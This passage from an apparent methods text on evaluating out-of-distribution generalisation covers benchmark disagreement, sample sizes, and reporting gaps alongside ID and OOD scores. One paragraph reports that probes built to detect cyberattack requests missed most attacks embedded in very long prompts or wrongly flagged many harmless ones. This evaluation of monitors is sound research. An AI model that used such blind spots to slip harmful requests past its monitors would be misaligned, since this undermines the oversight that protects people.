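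The partial correlation ρ is positive if the checkpoints that do better than expected on one dataset also do better than expected on the other. It was strongly positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. Neither model size nor the choice of training data produced a consistent pattern. Individual scores also differed sharply between datasets. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, got 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

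Part of this inconsistency may be noise. The OPT models scored close to 50% on three of the seven datasets, and a score at chance level varies at random, so it can't track anything. The study also covers only one task and compares checkpoints within a training run rather than finished models. The results are still a good reason not to infer general robustness from a single OOD dataset.

Tests that share a design don't necessarily agree either. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) measured how closely the results of different compositionality benchmarks agree. Two of SCAN's maximum compound divergence splits, built from the same data by the same procedure, had an agreement score of 0.52. One of them agreed just as closely with SCAN's length split, which tests something else. Some pairs of splits from different datasets scored above 0.8.

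In AI safety, relying on one test can miss serious failures. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and evaluated them on nine test sets, four of harmless prompts and five of attacks. On short attack prompts, two of the probes missed similar shares, 10.0% and 8.4%. When the attacks were inside very long prompts, the first probe missed 87.9% and the second missed none. But the second wrongly flagged 44.0% of harmless long prompts, while the first flagged none. No classifier was best on all nine sets.

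They also trained each type of probe with 100 seeds. Choosing the seed with the best validation score instead of the median seed lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average. Switching from a simple linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039.

### Reporting cases, spread and both scores

The number of cases needed depends on the claim. One withheld pair is enough to show that a model can fail on a new combination, but showing that it rarely fails takes many. Here, failing means a gap of more than 5 points. Assuming the tested pairs are a random sample, the last column below gives the largest share of all pairs on which the model could plausibly fail, at 95% confidence, if it failed on none of those tested. The middle column uses the 4.9-point spread between CLEVR-HOPE pairs.

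| Pairs tested | Standard error of average accuracy (points) | Share that could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 95% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 26% |
| 29 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 59 | 0.6 | 5% |

A paper should print the result for every withheld case, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues do in their appendix. Readers can then regroup the cases and see, for example, that results differ between size-shape and material-shape pairs. The diffusion study shows its results in a grid with one cell per combination, coloured by the model's accuracy.

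The spread between cases and the spread between seeds need separate figures, because a single "±" that combines them can't show whether another pair or another training run would change the result. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to separate them, a model that gives each group of questions its own random offset. If each withheld pair is a group, the standard deviation of those offsets measures how much accuracy varies between pairs. The researcher can add a second offset for each training run.

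The ID and OOD scores should stand beside the gap, because the same gap can mean very different things. Suppose two models each lose 4 points on a withheld pair:

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Error rate | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 95% | 1% to 5% | 5 times as many |
| Model B | 60% | 56% | 40% to 44% | 1.1 times as many |

Model A made almost no errors on familiar pairs, so the new combination probably caused most of its OOD errors. Model B's error rate was nearly as high on familiar pairs as on the new combination. In Kapl and colleagues' CLEVRTex test, a model that never saw the images answered about 42% of the OOD questions correctly. If that is the lowest accuracy to expect, Model A could lose at most 57 points and Model B at most 18.

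Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining their gap as the difference between the logarithms of the two errors, so doubling one error changes the gap by the same amount whatever its starting level. Ratios have the opposite weakness near 100% accuracy, where a fall from 99.9% to 99.5% also means five times as many errors but rarely matters in practice.
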